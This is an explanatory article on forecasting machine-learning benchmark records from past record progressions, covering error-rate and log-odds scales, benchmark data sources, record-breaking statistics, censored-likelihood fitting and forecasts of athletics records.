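# Forecasting machine-learning benchmark scores from the progression of past records

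## Benchmarks, records and what a forecast must say

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare machine-learning systems. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, a system's score is the share of photographs it puts in the right category. The record, or state of the art, is the best score reported by a given date. Downey and Slavitt chart the ImageNet record in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 2)*. It was close to 80% in 2017 and above 90% by 2022. A record progression is the list of successive records with their dates. It can only improve, because a worse result published later doesn't change the record. Statisticians have long modelled such progressions in athletics. The same kind of model can forecast benchmark scores, provided there is no breakthrough, meaning a change of method so large that earlier results stop being a guide to later ones.

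Researchers want forecasts of benchmark scores to help them judge whether more work on a problem is worthwhile. Downey and Slavitt give the example of ImageNet in 2017, when someone looking at past progress might have guessed, correctly, that scores could still improve. Others want forecasts to anticipate what AI systems will be able to do, and benchmark scores are among the few measures of capability with a numerical history. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, are also interested in sudden jumps. Part of the disagreement over whether AI will advance gradually or in an abrupt leap concerns how often progress is discontinuous, and one can count the discontinuities in past record progressions.

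### Scores, error rates and log loss

When every task has one right answer, accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right and the error rate is the share it gets wrong, so 92% accuracy is an 8% error rate. Erdil and Sevilla convert all their benchmarks to error rates, so lower is always better. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that random guessing already scores 50% on a test with two equally common categories, and that wrong labels in the test set may prevent any system from reaching 100%.

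Some benchmarks score probabilities instead of answers, usually by log loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the true answer, averaged over all tasks. A probability of 0.9 on the true answer gives a loss of 0.105 for that task, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A perfect score is zero and there is no upper limit, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Downey and Slavitt, in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 1)*, show a practice competition at DrivenData, a company that runs data-science contests, in which entrants had to tell honey bees from bumblebees in photographs. The best log loss fell from 0.4 to 0.12 in the first few days, which means the typical probability on the right answer (the geometric mean) rose from 67% to 89%.

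### Attempts and records

An attempt is one system or submission scored on the benchmark, whether or not it sets a record. Here are ten attempts on an invented benchmark over seventeen months.

| Attempt | Month | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | January | 30% |
| 2 | February | 34% |
| 3 | April | 24% |
| 4 | May | 27% |
| 5 | July | 20% |
| 6 | August | 41% |
| 7 | September | 22% |
| 8 | December | 21% |
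| 9 | March | 18% |
| 10 | May | 19% |

The record progression consists of each error rate in the last column that is lower than every rate above it. The first attempt counts automatically. The records are 30% in January, 24% in April, 20% in July and 18% the following March. These four records give three improvements, of 6, 4 and 2 percentage points, after waits of three, three and eight months.

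The record progression leaves out six attempts. Someone who has only the progression doesn't know that attempt 10 missed the record by a single point, that attempt 6 fell far short, or how many attempts there were. Three teams tried and failed to beat 20% between July and March, but the progression would show the same eight months without a new record if three hundred teams had failed, or if nobody had tried. Three hundred failures would suggest that 20% was near some limit, while an absence of attempts would give no evidence about a limit.

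On real benchmarks, the results discarded for not setting a record usually outnumber the records. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) covers around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks, an average of about 80 each. By comparison, the longest record progression that Erdil and Sevilla found among 435 benchmarks had 14 records.

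### When, by how much, and where it stops

Suppose it is June, and the record on the invented benchmark is 18%. A forecaster can ask when the record will next fall, by how much, and what error rate it will never go below. Erdil and Sevilla separate the timing of the next record from its size, and observe that predicting both would give the expected record for every future date. The forecaster simulates the series by drawing a waiting time and an improvement, applying the improvement to the record, and repeating until the target date. Thousands of runs give a spread of possible records on that date.

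The stopping point needs separate treatment because a series can keep producing records for ever without passing a certain level. If the improvements after 18% were one point, then half a point, then a quarter, and so on, the error rate would approach 16% but never reach it. For some purposes, only this limit matters. Downey and Slavitt began from a biological study that used measurements of penguins to predict their sex. The aim was to learn how different male and female penguins are, so the scientific answer would be the accuracy of the best conceivable model, and the accuracy of any actual model is only a lower bound on it.

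Any forecast needs a number and a date before anyone can test it. "Progress is slowing" commits the forecaster to very little, whereas "there is a 70% chance that the error rate will be below 17% by December" can be compared with the actual error rate in December. With enough forecasts of the second kind, readers can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

### The no-change baseline

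The baseline to beat is the forecast that the present record will stand. It is hard to beat because record progressions are flat nearly everywhere. On the invented benchmark, someone who predicted each month that the next month's record would equal the current one would have been right 13 times out of 16. Each of the three misses would have been no larger than one improvement, and improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate. The no-change baseline also has no parameters to estimate badly from four data points. A model that expects steady progress is slightly wrong in every flat month. In 2021, Sevilla left open the problem of beating this baseline when forecasting world records some weeks ahead in speedrunning, the competitive sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible.

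How much it means to beat the baseline forecast of no change depends on the test. On machine-learning benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement in each series and used the models to predict its size. Every hidden case was an improvement, so the baseline was bound to be wrong every time. Beating it on this test shows that a model has captured something about the typical size of improvements. The test doesn't measure whether the model can predict their timing, where the baseline is strongest. For speedruns, they also ran a harder test, in which the models forecast the record eight weeks ahead and the record may well not change.

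### The log-odds scale

Comparing improvements across benchmarks requires a common unit, and percentage points are a poor one. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10% on one benchmark and from 2% to 1% on another. The first drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but both halve the number of mistakes, and few people in the field would consider the second only a tenth as great an achievement.

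The log-odds of an error rate p is log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. It is −1.386 at 20% and −2.197 at 10%, a fall of 0.811. At 2% it is −3.892 and at 1% it is −4.595, a fall of 0.703, so the two improvements are nearly equal on this scale. When p is small, 1−p is close to 1 and the log-odds is almost log(p), so halving a small error rate always lowers the log-odds by about 0.7. The scale is also symmetrical around 50%, so raising accuracy from 1% to 2% on a very hard benchmark also lowers the log-odds of error by 0.703. A forecast made in log-odds always converts back to an error rate between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line fitted to falling error percentages eventually drops below 0%.

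Erdil and Sevilla use this scale for every machine-learning benchmark in their data, and deliberately tried no other, to avoid fitting their choices to the dataset. The scale assumes that the lowest possible error is zero. If bad labels make 1% the lowest reachable error, a fall from 2% to 1.5% is half of the improvement still possible, but it improves the log-odds by only 0.29.

Ott and colleagues instead divide each improvement by the total gain from the first record to the latest, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 for the invented benchmark. These normalised values are useful for drawing many histories on one chart but not for forecasting, because each new record changes the total and therefore all the earlier values.

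### Where the records come from

Ott and colleagues, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, and Erdil and Sevilla all took their data from Papers with Code, a website that started in 2018 and linked research papers to software and tables of benchmark results. Authors and third parties could both add results, which made the site large but patchy. To estimate how much was missing, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in the whole collection. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, roughly a third of that estimated total. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to somewhat over a half.

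Missing entries can create false records as well as shorten a series. If a website had missed attempt 5 in the table above, September's 22% and December's 21% would both have been wrongly counted as records, and the progression would have had five steps instead of four.

According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Meta, which had owned Papers with Code since 2019, closed it in July 2025, and the address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Codesota aims to succeed the site. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the losses that cannot be fully recovered. Some of the material survives. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes a set of the evaluation tables, and Ott and colleagues deposited a cleaned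 version of the data built on an export from July 2022. These copies can be used to test a model on past records, but they contain nothing from after the site closed. In May 2026 a Hugging Face engineer opened a revival at a new address. A week after launch it had about 3,000 evaluations, beginning with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports, according to Niels's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026).

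Competitions are a smaller source of data, but a better one in that they record every submission. Kaggle and DrivenData run contests lasting weeks or months on a fixed dataset. Downey and Slavitt plot every attempt in these contests as a dot, with the best score so far as a line beneath. In the bee contest, the line dropped steeply for a few days, stayed flat for almost a month, dropped once, stayed flat for several more weeks, and then dropped repeatedly in small steps in the last week. Deadlines evidently affect when records fall, so results from contests may not carry over to benchmarks that have no closing date.

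For current language models, the main collection is that of Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Sevilla did their work. It combines Epoch AI's own test runs with results from outside leaderboards, and anyone can download it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks from 2023 onwards and 264 models in the index built from these data. Epoch AI runs most models several times on the benchmarks it administers, so each score has a margin of error, which Papers with Code rarely provided. Its measurements can differ from reported scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, across 16 runs. It attributes the gap to differences in test settings. Ten points is more than any improvement in the invented table, so a record progression that mixes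 scores from different testers may show improvements that no system made. Epoch AI also gives priority to leading models, so its data are closer to a list of contenders for the record than to a sample of everything that people tried.

A newer approach is to have a language model read the papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used it to collect 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers, about 250 per dataset. Graph machine learning deals with networks such as molecules or citation links. The collection contains many attempts per dataset, but many are not new, because papers routinely report older methods alongside their own for comparison. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. A modeller who treated all 27,723 results as separate attempts at the record would count the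 same methods many times, often in badly tuned versions. Ritzert also warns that one ranking can mix results from different test procedures.

Even with these sources, records are scarce. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, only 51% had results from three or more dates. Researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks and neglect the rest. Even on a popular benchmark, a new record has to beat every earlier result, and researchers tend to move on to a harder test once scores approach the maximum. Erdil and Sevilla's 435 benchmarks yielded 1,552 improvements, fewer than four per benchmark. Four points are too few to fit a reliable curve, so Erdil and Sevilla first developed their method on speedrunning, where 25 categories supplied 1,731 world records. For the same reason, their benchmark model estimates all the series together, using data from the others to improve the estimate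 for each short series.

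## Records as the best of repeated draws

The simplest model of a record progression is the fixed-distribution model, which assumes no progress. Each attempt is an independent draw from an attempt distribution that never changes. Annual rainfall in a stable climate behaves roughly this way, since one wet year doesn't make the next one wetter, but a year still occasionally sets a record. Machine-learning research is different because teams learn from each other's work, but a forecaster still needs to know how many records would occur by luck alone before treating any of them as evidence of progress.

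### The chance that an attempt is a record

If scores are precise enough to rule out ties, each of two draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be the better one, so the second attempt beats the first with probability 1/2. With three attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the third is a record with probability 1/3. By the same symmetry, attempt n is a record with probability 1/n.

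Whether an attempt is a record depends only on the order of the scores, so this argument does not depend on the shape of the attempt distribution. For example, converting error rates to log-odds changes every score, but the same attempts remain records.

Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of records in n attempts:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

For ten attempts the sum is 2.9. The invented benchmark with ten attempts had four records, which is unremarkable because the standard deviation of the count is 1.2. That standard deviation assumes that records in this model are independent events, which Krug shows using the same symmetry in *Records in a changing world*. For example, attempt 10 has a 1/10 chance of being a record even if attempt 9 was one.

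The logarithm grows very slowly. The expected number of records is 3.9 for 27 attempts and 6.2 for 270, so the extra 243 attempts add only about 2.3 records. Each further tenfold increase adds about the same number. Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, reports that even mathematicians and statisticians greatly overestimate the number of records in long series. The expected number is 7.49 for a thousand attempts and 14.39 for a million.

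Glick checked the formula against 65 years of Vancouver rainfall. For each calendar month, he counted record highs and record lows, reading the years first forwards and then backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77, and the formula gives 4.76. The formula predicts the average well with no adjustable parameters, but agreement this close is partly luck, since individual counts ranged from 2 to 10 and the same exercise with hours of sunshine averages 4.67.

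Ties matter more for benchmarks than for rainfall. A test with 100 questions has only 101 possible scores, so it can never produce more than 101 records. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews calculations of how rounding affects the chance of a strict record, one that beats the old score instead of equalling it. This chance falls furthest below 1/n when scores have an upper limit, because later attempts cluster at the last few possible values. 1/n is therefore too high an estimate of the chance of a strict record on a nearly solved benchmark.

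### How long a record survives

Suppose a benchmark has had n attempts and will have m more. The current record will stand if the best of all n + m attempts is among the first n. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the record stands is n/(n + m).

Stewart (2026), in *Record Statistics of Non-Independent and Identically Distributed Random Variables*, works with the same probabilities one attempt at a time. The record survives the next attempt with probability n/(n + 1), the one after that with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and so on. In the product of these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which again leaves n/(n + m).

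When m equals n, the probability is 1/2, so a record that stands after 27 attempts has an even chance of surviving 27 more. It has a one-in-four chance of surviving 81 more and a one-in-ten chance of surviving 243 more. On the invented benchmark, the 18% error rate has a 91% chance of surviving the next attempt, which helps explain why the no-change baseline is hard to beat over short periods.

"As long again" refers to the age of the whole series. In this model, the age of a record does not affect its chance of being broken. After 27 attempts, a record set on the latest attempt has the same chance of being broken as one that has stood since the third.

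The rule's forecasts are also in attempts, so converting them to months requires an assumption about how often people try. If attempts on the invented benchmark continue at their past pace, the record has an even chance of lasting about another seventeen months.

The average wait for a new record is infinite because very long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. Stewart shows this for the second record in a series, even though that record comes at the second attempt half the time. Forecasters who use this model should therefore give a median date, or the chance of a new record by some date, rather than an average date. Gaps between records also tend to lengthen as attempts accumulate.

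### How large the improvements are

The tail of the attempt distribution, meaning how quickly exceptional scores become rare, determines the size of each improvement and whether the record can rise forever. According to a central theorem of extreme-value theory, for all the usual attempt distributions, the best of many draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. A single number, the shape parameter, identifies the type. In the table, higher scores are better.

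| Type | Shape parameter | Tail of the attempt distribution | Typical effect of a new record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibull | Negative | Stops at a finite endpoint | Closes a fixed share of the distance to the endpoint |
| Gumbel | Zero | Thins out quickly, usually without an endpoint | Adds a constant or slowly changing amount |
| Fréchet | Positive | Thins out slowly, without an endpoint | Raises the record by a fixed percentage |

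Scores that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 have a shape parameter of −1. If the record is 80, the next record is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100, so on average it closes half the remaining distance to 100. For an exponential distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel type, the average improvement is the same whether the record is low or high. For a Fréchet distribution in which scores twice as high are four times as rare, the next record is on average double the old one. All three distributions would produce 3.9 records on average in 27 attempts.

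Einmahl and He (2025) estimated a finite limit for sprint times in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*. They collected 25,244 times by 5,618 male athletes from 1991 to 2023, using several good times per athlete because they consider world records alone too little data for an accurate estimate. From roughly the fastest 5% of times, they estimated a shape parameter of about −0.20. At that value, a new record would on average close about a sixth of the gap between the current record and the limit, measured in speed. They estimate the men's limit at 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 9.49, and Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. They estimate the women's limit at 10.34 seconds, and the record is 10.49.

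These limits apply only under present conditions, as Einmahl and He stress, so they don't allow for better training or equipment. They are also sensitive to data and method. An earlier estimate by Einmahl and Jan Magnus, announced in a Tilburg University press release, used only the personal bests of 970 athletes and put the men's limit at 9.29 seconds. The two estimates differ by 0.27 seconds, more than ten times the gap between the new estimate and Bolt's record.

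On benchmarks, the type of tail depends on the scale. An error rate can't go below zero, so a distribution of error rates always has an endpoint. On the log-odds scale, the distribution has an endpoint only if error rates can't get arbitrarily close to zero. If no system can get below 3%, for example, the endpoint is −3.48.

### Records without improvement

In the fixed-distribution model, records keep falling even though nobody gets better. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, tried to separate this effect from real improvement. They used the annual best results in 22 men's events at the German championships. For each event, they assumed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the results from 1973 to 1984. They calculated the expected best of twelve further draws and compared it with the actual best from 1985 to 1996.

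In the 100 metres, the annual best in the first period averaged 10.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The best of twelve draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than the mean, which gives a forecast of 10.15 seconds for the best of the second period, with a standard error of 0.07. The actual best was 10.16. The average in the second period was still 10.35, so someone who compared the first period's average with the second period's best would have wrongly concluded that results had improved by almost two tenths of a second.

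In 18 of the 22 events, the actual best was within two standard errors of the forecast. In the other four (the discus, the 110 metres hurdles and the two walking races), it was clearly better. Gembris and colleagues then used annual world bests from the 1980s to forecast those of the 1990s. In nine of 19 events, the results beat the forecast by more than two standard errors, while in the discus they fell short by slightly more than two.

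The paper's abstract reports true improvement in 20 to 50% of disciplines and applies that range to the world records. The range appears to cover both datasets, since the counts are 4 of 22 (18%) in one and 9 of 19 (47%) in the other. The method misses some improvement. Ten of the German events had a better average in the second period by a fairly lenient statistical test, yet in six of those ten the best result was within the forecast range. But an event could also beat the forecast by chance more often than the standard errors imply, because they treat the mean and spread as known when each is estimated from only ten or twelve results.

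A company can produce the same effect by testing many versions of its own system. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. The paper used simulations and experiments on the site to show that choosing the best-scoring variant inflates the published rating. If the ratings of 27 equally good variants differed only by luck in the voting, the best rating would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality as well, so luck would account for only part of the winner's lead.

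### More attempts and better attempts

Except for weather records, a model that assumes a fixed distribution and a steady supply of attempts usually predicts too few records. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, gathered 171 progressions from sport, games, biology and technology, and found that the model reproduced almost none of them. Their selection made this likely, because they kept only progressions with at least ten new records, and a fixed distribution produces ten on average only after about 12,000 attempts. But the model is also known to predict too few records in athletics, and statisticians have long had two ways to correct it.

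In 1975 Yang studied records when the number of attempts per year grows but the distribution of their scores stays fixed. By symmetry, the chance that a given year brings a record is the number of attempts that year divided by the total so far, including that year's. If a benchmark had 80 attempts in earlier years and has 40 this year, the chance is 40/120, or one in three. The nth attempt still has a 1/n chance of setting a record, but the chance per year no longer has to fall. If the number of attempts grows by a factor a every year, the chance per year approaches (a − 1)/a, which is one half when attempts double annually.

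Yang wanted to explain why Olympic records fall so often. According to Krug, Yang estimated that the population of potential athletes grew by a factor of about 1.08 between Games. At that rate, the long-run chance of a new record in each event is only 7.4% per Games, far too low to match the actual frequency of records.

The model fits human lifespans better. Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, applied it to 1,943 people who lived to at least 110 and died between 1899 and 2014. Their number grew by about 6.8% a year, which implies a long-run chance of 6.3% a year that someone dies at a record age. The model predicts about eight records for the whole period, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and there were ten. This is only a mild test because the margin is so wide, and Medford and Vaupel point out that survival at high ages has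 improved as well.

Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, continued work they began in 1985 on a model in which ability improves. They illustrated it with results from the 400 and 800 metres. The score of attempt n is a random draw plus c times n, where c is the drift, the average gain from one attempt to the next. If the drift is positive and the random part has a finite average, the chance that an attempt is a record settles at a constant above zero instead of falling towards zero.

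For random draws from the Gumbel distribution, that constant is 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the spread of the draws and is a little smaller than their standard deviation. If the drift is a tenth of b, which would be hard to notice from one attempt to the next, the tenth attempt has a 15% chance of being a record instead of 10%, and the hundredth has a 9.5% chance instead of 1%. Drift also shortens the wait for new records. For exponential draws with a mean of 1 and a drift of 0.1, Stewart calculates that the second record comes at about the fourth attempt on average, whereas without drift the average is infinite.

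The effect of a small drift also depends on the tail. Wergen shows that the effect is strongest when the distribution has an upper limit, because scores cluster just below it and a slight shift can put new attempts above them all. With a Fréchet tail, the record is usually so far ahead of the other scores that a slight shift makes little difference. Krug finds a similar pattern when the spread of the attempts grows over time but their quality doesn't otherwise change. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum that rises in proportion to n, the hundredth attempt has about a 12.5% chance of being a record.

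Making more attempts can have the same effect on yearly best scores as making better attempts. The best of N draws from a Gumbel distribution has the same distribution as a single draw shifted upwards by b ln N. If the number of attempts grows by 8% a year, the yearly bests therefore behave like single draws that drift upwards by b ln 1.08 a year. Both models give a 7.4% chance of a record each year, and no analysis of the yearly bests could tell them apart. The difference matters when the distribution has a finite endpoint, because drift moves the endpoint, while extra attempts only bring the record closer to it. A forecaster estimating where a progression will stop would therefore benefit from knowing how many attempts were made.

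## Inferring the unseen attempts from the records

For many benchmarks, only the records survive because nobody kept the attempts that fell short. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom described how to fit the fixed-distribution model to such a series. One use they suggest is forecasting the scores of machine-learning systems on classification tasks "in the absence of new breakthroughs". Their method uses the periods without a new record as well as the records themselves. If the record stood at 80% throughout March, anyone who tried that month scored 80% or less, which is evidence of how good attempts usually are.

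### The likelihood of a record series

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability they give to the observed data, or the probability density when scores are continuous. To calculate it, Sevilla and Lindbloom divide time into equal periods and assume exactly one attempt in each. Higher scores are better. F(x) is the probability that an attempt scores x or less, and f(x) is the corresponding probability density at x.

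Suppose the record is r at the end of one period. If it rises to s in the next, the new attempt must have scored exactly s, which has density f(s). If it stays at r, the attempt scored somewhere below r, which has probability F(r). It can't fall. Records before r make no difference, because the attempts are independent and the next record depends only on r and the new attempt. The likelihood of the whole series is therefore a product with one factor per period:

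L = (product of f(record) over periods that set a record) × (product of F(record) over periods that did not)

The first period always sets a record. If five periods end with records of 11, 11, 12, 12 and 12, the likelihood is f(11) × F(11) × f(12) × F(12) × F(12). For normally distributed attempts with a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.010 if the mean is 10, 0.034 if it is 11 and 0.004 if it is 12, so 11 fits best of the three. Fitting only the two record scores would give a mean of 11.5, their average, which overestimates the typical attempt. The F factors correct for this because a higher mean makes it less likely that three of the five attempts would fail to beat the record.

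For error rates, where lower is better, a quiet period contributes 1 − F(r), the probability that the attempt did worse than the record.

The idea is older than machine-learning benchmarks. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies above or below some value, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study. Smith (1988), in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, applied the mathematics of censored data to athletics, treating each year's best performance as known exactly if it set a world record and otherwise known only to be worse than the record. Smith looked for the single most likely set of parameters, whereas Sevilla and Lindbloom keep every plausible set and weight each by how well it fits the data.

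### From a prior to simulated futures

Sevilla and Lindbloom demonstrate the method on artificial data. They drew 100 attempts from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, kept only the running record, and tried to recover both parameters from it. Their analysis is Bayesian and starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

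They first used a normal prior for the mean, centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 3, and an exponential prior for the standard deviation, with an average of 1. For the forecasts they switched to uniform priors, from 0 to 20 for the mean and from 0.5 to 1.5 for the standard deviation. The second range helps a lot because it rules out any standard deviation more than 50% above the true one. They acknowledge that they chose priors near the right answer and that nobody can do so with real data. They advise simulating record histories from a prior before using it, to check whether it implies absurd ones.

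A computer program then draws thousands of pairs of mean and standard deviation from the posterior. The program produced warnings that it might not be exploring the posterior properly, so Sevilla and Lindbloom had to make it take smaller steps. They attribute the warnings to how little information a single record series contains. When they fitted many series at once, the warnings disappeared and the method recovered the true parameters.

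To forecast, they take one pair from the posterior, draw 100 new attempts from the corresponding normal distribution, and update the record whenever an attempt beats it. Repeating this with 20,000 pairs gives 20,000 possible futures. The forecast probability that the record passes a given score by a given date is the share of futures in which it does.

Even someone who knew the true parameters could predict little about when the next record would come. Suppose the record is 12.5, a typical best score for 100 draws from this distribution. One attempt falls short of 12.5 with probability 0.9938, so the record still stands after 100 more attempts with probability 0.9938^100, or about 0.54. The rule n/(n + m), which uses neither the record nor the shape of the distribution, gives 0.50. This uncertainty comes from chance variation in the attempts, so more past data would not remove it.

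A real forecaster doesn't know the parameters either, which adds a second source of uncertainty that does shrink as data accumulate. In the artificial example, Sevilla and Lindbloom put the chance that the record passes 13 at about 17% when they average over the posterior and about 7% when they use the true parameters. The first figure is higher because some of the plausible parameter pairs have a wider spread than the true distribution, which makes scores above 13 more common. They say both figures are for period 125, but their code uses period 150. A hand calculation with the true parameters agrees with the code, giving a 6.5% chance that at least one of 50 further attempts exceeds 13, compared with 3.3% for 25 attempts.

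The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the attempt distribution. If attempt scores are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, about 22% of those that beat 12.5 also beat 13. If they follow a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 53% do. A short record series contains too few extreme scores to determine which shape is right, and Erdil and Sevilla later doubted whether to assume any shape. The likelihood works with any continuous distribution, including one with a floor on the error rate.

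Sevilla and Lindbloom's example shows that the method works when the data meet its assumptions, which is a necessary check. But they did not fit the model to any real benchmark, so the example gives no evidence that benchmark scores meet those assumptions.

### What a quiet month means

The assumption of one attempt per period looks false for benchmarks, where ten teams may submit results in one month and none in the next. It does less harm than one might expect if the number of attempts stays roughly constant. If every period has k attempts, a quiet period has probability F(r)^k, which is also the probability that the best of k attempts scores r or less. A forecaster can therefore treat the best attempt of each period as a single draw without knowing k. The fitted distribution then describes the best attempt of a period instead of a typical attempt.

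On the invented benchmark, a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to the four records and six censored failures has a mean error rate of about 26.5% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The ten attempts had a mean of 25.6% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the fit estimates the mean quite well from four records and a count of failures. It underestimates the spread, partly because it doesn't use the sixth attempt's very high error rate.

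Someone who knew only the dates of the records would count thirteen months without a new record as thirteen failed attempts. The fitted mean error rate would then be about 28.7%, which makes the attempts look worse than they were. The forecast chance of a new record would still be a little under 4% a month, about the same as when the forecaster counts failed attempts and converts to months at the past pace.

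A change in the number of attempts causes larger errors. Suppose researchers make one attempt a month on a benchmark for fifty months, then abandon it for another fifty. A forecaster who counts the empty months as failed attempts would give the record an even chance of surviving 100 further attempts. Under the fixed-distribution model, the correct chance is 50/150, or one in three. The error matters in practice because researchers do abandon benchmarks.

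Berdahl and colleagues faced this problem with their 171 record progressions. For many of the progressions, they couldn't tell whether anyone was still keeping records, so they left the time since the last record out of their analysis of waiting times. That avoids counting years without record-keeping as failures, but it also discards evidence wherever people kept trying.

A sudden increase in attempts causes the opposite error, making the forecast too optimistic. If fifty teams enter a contest in its final week and none beats the record, a forecasting model that assumes one attempt per week counts one failure instead of fifty. Unpublished tests, such as Meta's on Chatbot Arena, have a similar effect because the released model counts as one attempt even though it is the best of many.

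Published failures would make the count of attempts more accurate and would also provide their scores. In the record likelihood, an attempt that misses the record by half a point contributes the same factor as one that misses it by thirty. If the scores are known, the forecaster can replace each censored factor F(r) with the density f at the attempt's score, which makes the fit depend less on a few records.

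### Repeat competitors and hidden changes

Writing the likelihood as a simple product assumes that the attempts are independent, and in sport they aren't. Sergey Bubka set 19 records in the men's pole vault in ten years, according to Berdahl and colleagues, and four athletes account for 48 of the 55 records in the women's event. A forecaster who multiplies 19 f factors for Bubka's records treats them as independent evidence about what pole vaulters can do. Since they all come from one exceptional athlete, the posterior is too narrow. The same problem arises on benchmarks when records come from successive versions of one company's model.

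To see how much the records leave out, Berdahl and colleagues collected the finishing times of the top 100 men and top 100 women in the Berlin, Boston, Chicago, London and New York marathons. About 14% of these runners had also been in the top 100 the year before. By contrast, every horse in the Kentucky Derby is new each year, so the assumption of independent draws is much closer to the truth there.

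In New York, the course record improved by 15% in the race's first five years and by only another 5% over the next forty. The top-100 times show that the distribution of attempts was still changing during years when the record hardly moved. Around the early 1980s, the elite runners were improving quickly and finishing close together. After 1983, their average time got slower and the times spread out, so the hundredth finisher fell further behind the winner.

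Berdahl and colleagues also compared the top-100 times for every pair of years in the same marathon, testing whether the two samples could come from one distribution. The earliest years differed clearly from later ones, while recent years mostly resembled each other. They concluded in 2017 that a fixed distribution described current marathon running reasonably well. But their test can miss gradual change, because it compares only two years at a time and they required strong evidence to call those years different. Later data, through 2024, show a clear improvement among the fastest women in Chicago.

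*Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* relaxes the assumption of independence, describing a record likelihood for attempts that depend on each other and whose average shifts over time. This likelihood is no longer a simple product. Each unseen attempt affects the probabilities of its neighbours, so the calculation has to average over all combinations of unseen scores together. Simulation makes this feasible, and the method has been applied to Olympic high jump records. The forecaster still has to specify how attempts depend on each other, which is hard to learn from a series that omits most of them.

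### Forecasts of mile and marathon records

Athletics has a long history of published forecasts whose dates have passed, which benchmarks mostly lack. Smith fitted several models to world records in the mile and the marathon, allowing the distribution of annual bests to improve over time. Mile times had improved linearly since 1931, while marathon times had improved steadily until 1965 but only slightly afterwards. In both races, a normal distribution did at least as well as the extreme-value distributions, although extreme-value theory is the more obvious choice for annual bests.

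Neither pattern lasted. Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026) gives the men's marathon record as 2:09:36 in 1967, 2:06:50 in 1988 and 1:59:30 in 2026. The record fell by an average of about 8 seconds a year in the first interval and nearly 12 in the second. At the 1967–1988 pace, it would have been about 2:01:50 in 2026.

Improvement in the mile record slowed instead. In 1965, when the record was 3:53.6, the Oxford physiologist B. B. Lloyd forecast a time of 3:41 by 2000, assuming that the trend of the past fifty years would continue. The record in 2000 was 3:43.13, according to Paleo-Future (2007), which reprints a newspaper report of the forecast. Lloyd's forecast was only about two seconds too fast, and the record had improved by more than four-fifths of the amount he predicted. But the same trend would have brought the record to about 3:32 by 2026, and Josh Kerr's recent 3:42.66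 is less than half a second faster than the record in 2000.

Forecasters have also missed by wider margins. *Outside* recalls a 1976 *Scientific American* article that predicted a 3:30 mile by 2028, and a 1981 remark by the British runner Ron Hill that 2:05 would be a realistic limit for the marathon. Paul Tergat ran 2:04:55 in 2003. Hill's estimate was a personal judgement rather than a model's forecast, but he made it during the period of slow improvement that Smith later found in the records.

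The two-hour marathon is a better test because several forecasters gave dates. The statistics magazine Significance (2014) published a forecast based on Smith's model, with a straight-line trend and Gumbel-distributed annual bests. The forecast used only the years since 1988, because the population of top runners had changed so much that older data would bias it. World records were set in ten of those 27 years, far more than the 3.9 expected from a fixed distribution, so the model needed to allow for some improvement.

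Downey (2023) took a simpler approach in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, fitting a straight line to the speeds of the world records. Years without a record affect the fit only by leaving longer gaps between the points.

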